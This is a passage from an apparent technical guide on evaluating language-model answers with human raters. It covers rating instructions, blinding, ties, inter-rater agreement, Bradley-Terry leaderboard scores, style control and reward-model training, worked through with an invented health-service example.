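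### Instructions and training items

Instructions can ask raters to apply a common standard or to give their own opinion. Safety ratings need a common standard, so the instructions should explain how to apply its levels in unclear cases. Overall preference ratings should reflect the raters' own views. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good because they were studying how people differ.

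Raters may need more than definitions of the criteria. Popp and colleagues defined all their criteria, but raters still struggled to separate readability from fluency. Nearly half had trouble judging honesty, partly because they felt they needed to know the author's intent. Many were initially unsure whether to compare a text with the source or with the question. Some had to ask the supervisor before they could finish, which an online rater could not have done.

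A small supervised pilot is a good way to find such problems. The service could watch five raters work through 20 answers, then rewrite any instruction they ask about. A comment box is a poor substitute, since Popp and colleagues' participants often wrote nothing until someone reminded them.

Training items are answers that the service has already scored. A rater scores them before starting the real work and then sees the agreed score with an explanation. For example, a rater might give a safety score of 5 to an answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone with a stomach ulcer. The software would then show that clinicians gave it 1, because ibuprofen can make ulcers bleed. This training is useful for safety and truthfulness, but it would defeat the purpose of an overall vote by teaching raters to repeat the service's preferences.

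The service can also mix a few items with known answers into the real work to catch raters who have stopped paying attention. Aroyo and colleagues looked for other signs of inattention, such as giving every conversation the same label or working much faster than the median of 120 seconds, and removed 19 of their 123 raters. Rules for removing raters should be fixed in advance and should not depend on whether a rater agrees with the others, since removing dissenters would raise agreement without improving the ratings.

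### Blinding, random order and pay

Raters who know which company made an answer may judge the company instead of the answer, so the service should hide the assistants' names, remove their self-introductions, and show both answers in the same layout.

Raters can sometimes recognize a model even when its name is hidden. Users of Scale AI's platform could have recognized their usual assistant by its voice, so Gosai and colleagues gave it a new voice in every comparison and matched the two voices by gender. They also held back the faster response until both were ready to start. In HUMAINE, participants watched the answers appear and could see which model was slower, and some complained about speed in their comments. Speed is reasonable to measure if waiting times matter for the service, but it shouldn't affect a rating of the text.

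The software should put assistant A's response on the left for a random half of the pairs, so that position doesn't favor one assistant. It should also shuffle the questions for each rater, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. Gosai and colleagues found that people slightly preferred the first response when they listened to the answers, because the two played one after the other. The effect was close to zero with written answers.

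Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the item, which rewards raters for rushing. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, as did Prolific, while Popp and colleagues paid €12. None of these studies compared pay rates, so they don't show whether higher pay improves ratings. If a comparison takes three minutes (an invented figure), three lay votes on each of the service's 300 pairs would take 45 hours and cost £405 at £9 an hour. Even at double the pay, lay votes would cost far less than having doctors rate every answer.

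### HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026) combined many of these choices in one large study, HUMAINE, which collected judgments on 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruits paid research participants and supplied the people for this study. The company therefore has an interest in showing that carefully recruited raters are worth paying for.

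The researchers recruited people to fill 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. The groups overlapped, so a young Hispanic Democrat belonged to three of them. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and the researchers then weighted the groups to match the census.

A participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. Sending both models the same messages kept the conversations comparable, although a follow-up question might suit one model's last answer better than the other's. Participants had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. A language model detected low-effort messages and warned the people who sent them. Participants had to leave after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of them.

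Afterwards, the participant chose a winner or a tie on five dimensions:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

The researchers derived the first four from a pilot study, using factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Other models' ranks varied by dimension. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second for fluidity and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

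Rankings also depended on age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

Some movement in the rankings is inevitable, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically. But chance should affect all the groups about equally, since they contributed similar numbers of comparisons, so the larger shifts for age are probably real. Participants chose their own topics, though, and older people may have asked about different things, so the shifts don't show that older and younger people would disagree about the same answers.

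The later results in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which cover 51 models and run through June 2026, suggest that demographics matter less for individuals. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. Yet some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

These two results are compatible. Suppose, hypothetically, that 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer model X to model Y. Knowing a person's group barely helps predict their vote, but X wins in one group and loses in the other. A service that recruits only young volunteers could therefore pick the wrong winner, even if age barely helps predict each volunteer's vote.

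The same update suggests that people don't judge the dimensions separately. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation across the five ratings. Prolific attributes this to a halo effect, though real overlap between the dimensions could explain part of it. In about 17% of decisive votes, participants preferred the losing model on at least one dimension, so they weren't just repeating one answer.

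### What a tie can mean

In Petrova and colleagues' data, participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety but only 10% on overall winner. The other dimensions fell in between, such as communication style, where the tie rate was 17% to 20%, depending on age.

The researchers say the models may have been equally safe, but they also suggest that ordinary conversations make safety hard to assess. Participants often talked about sports, technology or cooking, and a conversation about cooking rarely shows whether a model would give dangerous medical advice. Prolific's earlier account of the project also raises the possibility that the safety question often didn't apply.

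A rater may also call a tie because they lack the knowledge to notice a difference. Suppose two patients ask about taking ibuprofen. For the first, responses A and B both advise against it for the same correct reason. The second patient takes lithium. A warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a harmful level, but B approves the combination. A rater who doesn't know about this interaction may call both pairs a tie. The two votes look identical in the data, but a pharmacist would vote for A in the second pair.

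Some ties depend more on the rater than on the answers. In Prolific's later data, a person's past votes helped predict whether they would call a tie on a new pair. In the original study, participants aged 55 and over called an overall tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. For task performance, the rates were 39% and 32%. The older participants may have been more cautious, or may have found it harder to tell the models apart.

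With so many ties, the remaining votes can't support a confident ranking. In Prolific's first release of the data, Grok 3 had a small lead on trust, ethics and safety, and the company advised readers to treat that lead with caution. In the later paper, which added one model and more comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first.

The service can learn more from ties by splitting the tie option. Gosai and colleagues offer "Both Good" and "Both Bad", a distinction that matters a great deal when deciding whether to use either assistant. The service could add "does not apply" and "I can't tell". It could also include a few pairs with a known difference, such as a deleted warning. If lay raters call most of these pairs ties, their other safety ties are not evidence that A and B are equally safe.

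Removing the tie option would produce more votes for A or B, but some of them would be guesses. It is better to let raters record ties and to account for them in the analysis, as HUMAINE's statistical model does by giving ties their own probability.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. This can be misleading when one judgment is very common. If both raters call almost everything a tie, they will usually agree even if neither reads the answers.

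Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters compare A and B on safety for 100 questions and record each pair as either a tie or a difference. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) They agree on 90 ties and 2 differences. In 4 pairs only the first rater sees a difference, and in another 4 only the second does. Observed agreement is 0.92.

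Each rater called a tie 94 times and a difference 6 times. By chance, both would call a tie in 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of pairs and a difference in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so expected agreement is 0.8872.

κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

Now suppose the raters choose an overall winner for the same 100 questions, without ties. They agree on 40 wins for A and 40 for B. On another 10 questions, the first rater prefers A and the second prefers B, and on the last 10 their preferences are reversed. Observed agreement is only 0.80. But each rater chose each assistant 50 times, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50.

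κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The overall votes are the better result, even though raw agreement was 80% for them and 92% for the safety ratings. The service needs safety ratings to identify pairs in which one answer is more dangerous, but the second rater confirmed only 2 of the 6 differences the first rater flagged. The second rater agreed with 40 of the first rater's 50 overall preferences for A. One rater's overall vote is therefore a much better predictor of another rater's judgment than a safety flag is.

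Kappa can be misleading when one label is rare, because it then depends heavily on a few items. The safety result depends almost entirely on the 10 pairs that at least one rater flagged. If the raters had agreed on a difference in 4 of those pairs instead of 2, and each had flagged 3 of the others alone, kappa would have been 0.54. The service should publish the counts along with kappa and include more questions on which the assistants are likely to differ in safety, such as questions about drug interactions rather than vitamin C.

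Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. For larger panels, or when some ratings are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. For numerical scores, they often use an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between answers with the total variation in the scores. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that many studies omit these statistics or report them without interpreting them.

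### Error or a different view

A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose two of three raters see nothing wrong with telling the patient on lithium to take ibuprofen, and the third flags an interaction. The third rater is right, but a majority vote would overrule them. The service should settle this by checking a reliable drug reference. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends treating disagreement on such questions as a warning that calls for expert review and cautious decision rules.

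Ratings of tone can't be checked against a reference book. If an answer begins "Don't worry, this is very common", one patient may feel reassured and another dismissed. If the service trained its raters to all give the same score, it would lose the information that some patients dislike the phrase.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar divide in what people want from AI. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. They gave an average of 54 to whether a model should reflect their values, and those answers varied widely. Ratings also differed when people asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

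Many safety questions involve both kinds of disagreement. Whether a joke about a religion is harmful depends partly on its likely effects and partly on what people consider acceptable. The experts in DICES may have recognized dangers that the crowd missed, or may have had a lower tolerance for offense. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating, poor task design and unclear items.

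Asking the same people again a month later would help, because whether a rater repeats or reverses their vote probably shows whether they had a firm opinion. Prolific has not yet run such a study on HUMAINE, and Popp and colleagues didn't test repeatability either. The service would still need an outside check on facts, since a rater can make the same mistake twice.

### Keeping the distribution of ratings

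If some disagreement is legitimate, an average or majority vote discards part of the result. An answer averages 3 out of 5 whether every rater scores it 3 or half score it 1 and half score it 5, and a health service would want to know which happened.

Small panels make it easier to miss a minority's objections. Suppose 30% of patients would find an answer offensive. If three patients are chosen at random as raters, the majority will accept the answer 78% of the time, and there is a 34% chance that none of the three will object. A panel of 100 would almost always accept it by majority vote too, but the individual ratings would show that about 30% objected.

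PRISM shows that this matters when choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels of participants choosing one model for everyone, then checked how well that model suited different people. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that served the US population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off. The all-white panels would have looked like the better choice if judged only by the overall average.

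Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared with three others. The service may still have to choose one assistant for its website, but it shouldn't describe that assistant as what patients want if more than half would have chosen another.

Keeping individual ratings also allows later uses that averages alone would not. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data to study how to adapt models to individual people, which is possible because each rating is linked to the person who gave it.

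There are good reasons not to keep the full distribution of ratings for every answer. DICES kept ratings from 104 people per conversation, but most rating tasks use three to five, and three are too few to estimate the spread of opinion on a single answer. Storing detailed profiles with the ratings also creates privacy risks, especially when people have discussed their health. If the raters were careless, the full distribution preserves their mistakes along with their views.

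A reasonable plan is to collect three ratings on most answers and perhaps 50 on a small sample chosen for sensitive topics or tone. The service can store every rating and report the sample's share of low scores next to its average. For answers about drug interactions, it should keep the ratings to check its raters but base the score on the verified answer.

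## Turning ratings and votes into scores

The health information service now has clinicians' ratings of single answers and lay raters' votes between pairs. It can average the ratings, but because A and B answered the same 300 questions, it should first subtract B's rating from A's on each question to cancel out the question's difficulty. In an invented example, A's truthfulness rating is 0.2 points lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√300, or about 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34 points in B's favor.

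The votes need a statistical model to turn them into scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model in 1952. It gives each competitor a score *s*, and the difference between two scores determines how often one competitor beats the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

This is the logistic function, which gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Equivalently, the score difference is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning.

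Suppose 100 lay raters each vote on a different question, without ties, and A wins 60 times (an invented result, used throughout this section). A's odds are 60/40 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. Leaderboards usually multiply such gaps by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, to get numbers that look like chess ratings. A therefore leads by about 70 points. Only differences between scores matter, so the operator can set one competitor's score to any number. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes the company's public ranking of chat models, fixes Llama 4 Maverick at 1000.

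The standard error of the gap is √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.204. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.805, or roughly 1 to 140 points. The interval barely excludes a tie in quality, but its upper end corresponds to A winning 69% of the time. Four times as many votes would halve the interval's width. Extra votes on the same questions would help less, because they don't show how A and B compare on other questions.

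The model is useful when there are more than two assistants, because it can predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 in each case, so the predicted odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a 69% chance. With only two assistants, the model just restates each one's share of the votes. A program finds the scores that make all the observed votes most probable.

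Chatbot Arena originally used Elo, which adjusts two competitors' scores after each vote and so gives recent votes more influence. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but less sense for a fixed language model. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain that they switched to Bradley-Terry because it is better for statistical estimation. University of Michigan researchers tested four ranking methods and found that they could produce different rankings from the same votes, according to the university's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

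### Circular preferences and divided groups

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one scale of quality explains every comparison. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than it beats B.

Real preferences can be circular. Suppose a third of patients rank three assistants in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance in every comparison, although one assistant in each pair actually wins two thirds of the votes.

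The early Chatbot Arena win rates that Chiang and colleagues published contain an apparent circle. Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 51% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time. Each figure comes from 351 to 869 votes, so chance could easily have produced the circle. An evaluator should check for larger ones by comparing the scoring model's predictions with each pair's actual result.

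Chiang and colleagues compute their intervals with a method that remains valid when the Bradley-Terry formula is only an approximation. The intervals then describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but they don't make those scores better at predicting circular preferences.

A single score can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose that half of the 100 raters were under 50 years old and 40 of them chose A, while only 20 of the 50 older raters did. A still has 60 wins and a 70-point lead overall, but it leads by 241 points among younger raters and trails by 70 among older ones.

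*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures this by how often two groups of voters prefer opposite models in the same pair, and it reports substantial differences between groups on LMArena. The evidence from HUMAINE is more limited. The smallest ethnic group in that analysis cast 1,392 votes across the 105 possible pairs of 15 models, or about 13 votes per pair, so many apparent reversals could be due to chance.

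The paper's title refers to a voting rule that can assign probabilities to several models instead of naming one winner. In the circular example, each assistant would get a probability of one third. That might suit a service that can send different patients to different assistants, but it doesn't help a service that can afford only one contract.

### Ties

The basic model has no place for ties. Roger Davidson added one in 1970. His version gives each of the three possible outcomes a weight:

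- A wins: *e*^*s*_A
- B wins: *e*^*s*_B
- tie: *ν* × √(*e*^*s*_A × *e*^*s*_B)

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The number *ν* (nu), which the program estimates from the votes, sets how common ties are overall. For a given *ν*, ties are most likely when the two scores are equal.

Suppose the service had allowed ties and the 100 votes had been 45 for A, 30 for B and 25 ties. Davidson's model gives *ν* = 0.68 and a gap of 0.405, so A's lead is still 70 points. But only 75 votes favor one assistant over the other, so the interval widens to between −10 and 151 points. A common alternative counts each tie as half a win for each side. That gives A 57.5 wins out of 100 and shrinks its lead to about 53 points. Evaluators should therefore say which method they used when they publish scores.

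Ties may not indicate similar quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Chatbot Arena votes in which 30–40% of votes were ties. For 3,000 comparisons from one set, they had GPT-4.1 judge how difficult and subjective the questions were. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often they tied, except that ties were slightly rarer among the 10% of comparisons with the widest gaps.

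Tang and colleagues also tested four systems that update ratings after each vote. Ignoring ties made the systems' predictions of later votes 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though those votes included ties. Removing the same number of votes at random didn't produce a similar improvement. The improvement is small, and the researchers didn't test Davidson's model, but the result is a reason not to treat 25 ties as 25 pieces of evidence that A and B are equally good. If many of the service's questions are as easy as "Is ibuprofen a painkiller?", the assistants will often tie even if one is better on drug interactions.

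### Correcting an unrepresentative sample

Petrova and colleagues used Davidson's treatment of ties in a larger model for HUMAINE. The model gives each assistant a baseline score and adjusts it for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group. It is hierarchical, so it estimates the groups' adjustments together instead of separately. If a small group casts a few unusual votes, its adjustment stays close to zero until more votes support it. The researchers then weight the groups by their share of the census population.

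The service could do a simpler version with its two age groups. Half its raters were under 50, but suppose 70% of its patients are 50 or older. A's expected share of the vote among patients is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%, which reduces its lead from 70 points to 14. The interval for that share is about 42% to 62%, so the service no longer has good evidence that its patients prefer A.

Weighting corrects only for characteristics the evaluator recorded. If the older raters were unusually comfortable with computers, giving their votes more weight would not represent patients who struggle with a website.

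### Intervals and ranks

When a leaderboard lists models by score alone, readers may take a two-point lead seriously. Scale AI instead ranks each model one place below the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own, so a model with none above it ranks first. In September 2025, four models shared third place, with scores from 1065.8 to 1075.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the seventh-highest score, 1059.8, but ranked fourth because only three models had intervals wholly above its own.

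Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, also used shared ranks until November 2025. It now publishes a raw rank (the model's position by score) and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals are entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Under these rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Scale AI's table would have a raw rank of 7 and a spread of 4 to 7. Two models' intervals can overlap even when the votes clearly favor one of them, so a spread can make a ranking look less certain than it is.

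Models also receive very different numbers of votes. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Since July 2025, Arena has also given more weight to votes from less common matchups, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This makes the ranking depend less on which models appeared most often, but it widens the intervals because a smaller number of votes has more influence.

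The intervals cover only chance variation between votes. They don't account, for example, for developers who test several variants privately and release the best one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. The method searches for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. Still, ranking first instead of second is a weak reason for a buyer to pay much more for a model.

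### Style control

Voters may prefer A partly because its answers are longer. Style control estimates this effect by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (*s*_A − *s*_B) + *γ* × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The coefficient *γ* (gamma) measures how strongly an answer's relative length is associated with winning. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a 20-word difference count more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The program estimates *γ* and the scores together, so the scores compare answers as if they were equal in length.

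Suppose the program attributes 0.25 of A's 0.405 lead to its extra length. That leaves 0.155, or about 27 points, which corresponds to winning 54% of the votes. Even if the estimate for length were exact, the interval would run from −43 to 96 points, so the service could no longer say with confidence that raters prefer A for anything besides its length.

Style control works only if the difference in length between the two answers varies from question to question. If assistant A's answers were always exactly twice as long as assistant B's, no one could tell from the votes whether people preferred A or preferred longer answers. A service with two assistants should check that the difference varies before using style control. Chatbot Arena is less affected because it compares many models that write at different lengths.

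LMSYS, the research group that founded Chatbot Arena, introduced style control there in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes terms for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. After scaling the features to make them comparable, the researchers found a coefficient of 0.249 for length and 0.031 for lists, with smaller ones for headings and bold text. Rankings changed considerably:

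| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models had ranked alongside or above much larger ones, but fell well below them when LMSYS controlled for style. Length was the strongest style factor overall, but not for every model. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, but to 8th when it controlled only for formatting.

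Later versions added more terms. In 2025, Arena tried controlling for emojis and emotional tone. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena then found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

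### Whether style control removes too much

An answer's length may be related to its quality, unlike its position on the screen. Suppose A's answers are longer because they explain when ibuprofen is dangerous. Patients may vote for A because of that warning, but the program's only information is that the longer answer won. It could attribute those votes to length and penalize A for giving more complete answers.

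LMSYS acknowledges this problem. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 without a term for length and 0.031 with one, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The coefficient for length may likewise include the effect of useful content that nobody measured.

Scale AI's results are harder to interpret. An answer 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. But people also preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that they associated the delay with careful thought, or that something else about the slower models' answers explains the result. Controlling for loading time lowered the ranks of Claude models that reason at length before answering, and may have removed some credit they deserved.

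Even when style is separate from content, removing its effect may be a mistake. When LMSYS introduced the method, it argued that human preference depends on both the style and the content of an answer. LMArena, which has since shortened its name, also listed tone and formatting among the components of preference. For example, a patient looking for the maximum dose is better served by a short list than by the same facts in a dense paragraph.

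The unadjusted score estimates which assistant people would choose as it is, while the controlled score estimates which they would choose if both wrote at the same length and with the same formatting, provided that the added terms capture only style. Style affected votes differently in Arena's ranking of search assistants, so Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for that ranking in August 2025.

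The service can publish both scores and run an experiment to explain the difference. An editor could shorten a random half of A's answers without removing any facts or warnings, and new raters could compare them with B's. If A's lead falls from 70 to about 27 points for the shortened answers, length probably helped A. If it stays near 70, the raters were rewarding the content.

### Combining the dimensions

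The scores so far describe overall preference, but the service also has ratings on its four dimensions. It can put truthfulness, for example, on the same scale by treating the answer with the higher truthfulness rating on each question as the winner and fitting a second Bradley-Terry model. If A trails B by 90 points on this score, B's answer is rated more truthful in about 63% of the pairs without a tie.

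A weighted average combines the two results into one number. If truthfulness has weight *w* and preference has the rest, A's combined lead is:

70 × (1 − *w*) − 90 × *w* = 70 − 160*w*

A wins when the weight on truthfulness, *w*, is less than 70/160, or about 44%, and B wins above that. This threshold also depends on the choice of style control. With a preference lead of 27 points, it falls to about 23%.

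| Weight of truthfulness | A's combined lead, original votes | A's combined lead, with style control |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38 | 4 |
| 30% | 22 | −8 |
| 40% | 6 | −20 |
| 50% | −10 | −32 |
| 60% | −26 | −43 |

Voting data cannot determine the correct weight, because the weight depends on how much patient satisfaction the service would give up for more accurate answers. Clinicians and patients may make that value judgment differently. Preference points and truthfulness points have the same units only because the same formula produced them. Losing 90 points through wrong doses is worse than losing 90 points through harmless slips about brand names.

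Weights can also mislead when the service averages ordinary ratings. If both assistants score about 4.9 out of 5 for safety, that dimension will hardly affect the result, even if it carries half of the total weight. Rescaling each dimension to have the same spread would give safety more influence but also magnify tiny differences that may be due to chance.

A minimum threshold prevents a pleasant style from making up for a serious fault. The service could reject any assistant that gives dangerous advice in more than 3% of its answers, then choose between the rest by preference. A threshold suits qualities for which patients need a guaranteed minimum more than a good average. But a tiny difference around the limit can decide the outcome. If clinicians find 6 dangerous answers among A's 300, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 4%. The service must state in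 advance whether the observed rate or the top of the interval has to be below the limit.

Reporting each dimension separately avoids the need for weights or limits. Wu and Aji proposed this after finding that a single rating could favor fluent answers with factual errors, and HUMAINE publishes a ranking for each of its dimensions. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. Separate scores let a hospital and a general health website reach different decisions from the same data. But someone at the service still has to choose between A and B, and without a stated rule, nobody else can check how that person weighted the scores.

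The service should therefore choose its rule before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust the weights to favor a supplier. It should publish the weights, the separate scores, the weight at which the winner changes, and how much sampling error could shift that weight. With only 100 votes, the interval for A's preference lead runs from 1 to 140 points, so the weight on truthfulness at which B overtakes A ranges from about 1% to 61%, even if the 90-point gap in truthfulness is exact. Either assistant could therefore win at a weight of 30% or 50%.

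## Training a model to predict human preferences

The health information service has judgments on 600 answers, but its chosen assistant will write thousands more, and an update to A or B would make those judgments outdated. A preference predictor can score new answers within minutes once someone has trained it on human judgments or, if it is a general language model, adjusted its output to match them.

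### How a reward model learns from votes

Most reward models start as ordinary language models. A language model turns the text it has processed into a long list of numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next word. Developers replace that last step with a small layer that turns the list into a single score, the reward. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The developers supply a question, the answer that raters chose and the answer that they rejected.
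2. The model scores each answer separately.
3. The logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the scores into a predicted vote.
4. A formula turns the prediction into a loss, which is large when the prediction is bad, and a program changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it.

Unlike a leaderboard, which has one score per assistant, a reward model scores each answer from its text.

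The loss for one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)

Here *r* is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent formula in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a public test of reward models.

Suppose the model scores two answers about ibuprofen at 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the first answer wins. If raters chose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If they chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the correction to the model is more than twice as large.

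A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, while one that assigns 99% to the answer the rater rejected has a loss of 4.6 on that pair. High confidence therefore lowers the average loss only when raters nearly always agree. If 7 out of 10 raters prefer answers that mention a pharmacist, the model minimizes its average loss by predicting 70%, which requires a score difference of about 0.85.

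### Scores compare answers to the same question

Only differences between scores matter, as on a leaderboard. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores doesn't change the model's loss, and that amount can differ from question to question, as Wang, Dong and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2* (2024). An answer about ibuprofen with a reward of 4 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about hay fever with a reward of 2. Rewards also have no natural range. One model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained for *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test.

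The service could still subtract B's reward from A's on each question and average the results, since any amount that depends only on the question cancels out. But it couldn't use these rewards to reject every answer below a fixed safety limit. For that, it needs a model that predicts ratings on a scale with defined levels.

### HelpSteer: predicting several ratings at once

For Nvidia's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), about 200 people in the US scored some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on this data predicts five scores for each answer instead of a single overall score. Its loss is the squared difference between each predicted score and the human score. For example, if raters gave an answer 3 for correctness and the model predicted 2.4, that would add 0.36 to the loss.

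Each answer in HelpSteer was rated by one person. HelpSteer2 has fewer answers (21,362, written for 10,681 prompts), but at least three people rated each one. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on four datasets and tested each version on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of answers where the better one is known. Accuracy was 66.1% after training on HelpSteer, 73.9% with HH-RLHF, 79.1% with the volunteer-written Open Assistant and 88.8% with HelpSteer2. A larger Nvidia model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 92.0%. More careful rating probably helped, but HelpSteer2 also contains answers from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more raters.

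The researchers still needed a single score to rank answers, so they used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. These weights best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, but a health service might want different ones. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 in the human ratings. The researchers suggest this is because factual accuracy matters more once nearly all answers are coherent, but a halo effect may also have raised the correlation, since the same people gave both scores.

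HelpSteer2-Preference added raters' direct choices between the two answers to each prompt, with the chosen answer marked "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could then compare training on ratings with training on choices. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the best trained on choices scored 92.7%, a difference too small to matter. The best method for training on choices multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. If raters had called the second ibuprofen answer "much better", the loss in the earlier example would have been 3.51 instead of 1.17. Training on choices without using their strength gave a score of 91.5%.

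Training first on helpfulness ratings and then on choices between answers raised accuracy to 93.7%, and further adjusting the model's weights raised it to 94.1%. Ratings and choices seem to contain different information, because when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset has 40,476 pairs, judged by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. It covers programming, science and 13 languages besides English, and records how strong each preference was, with short written reasons. On two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, models trained on the dataset scored 82.4% and 73.7%, about 10 percentage points above the previous best reward models.

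### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the question

A fixed formula gives safety the same importance in a question about lithium as in a request for a birthday poem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which changes the weights to suit the question:

1. A language model processes the question and answer, and a final layer gives the answer 19 scores, such as honesty, safety and code readability.
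2. A correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score. The researchers chose the multiples so that the corrected scores had no correlation with verbosity in a large reference dataset.
3. A small network processes only the question and produces 19 weights that add up to 1.
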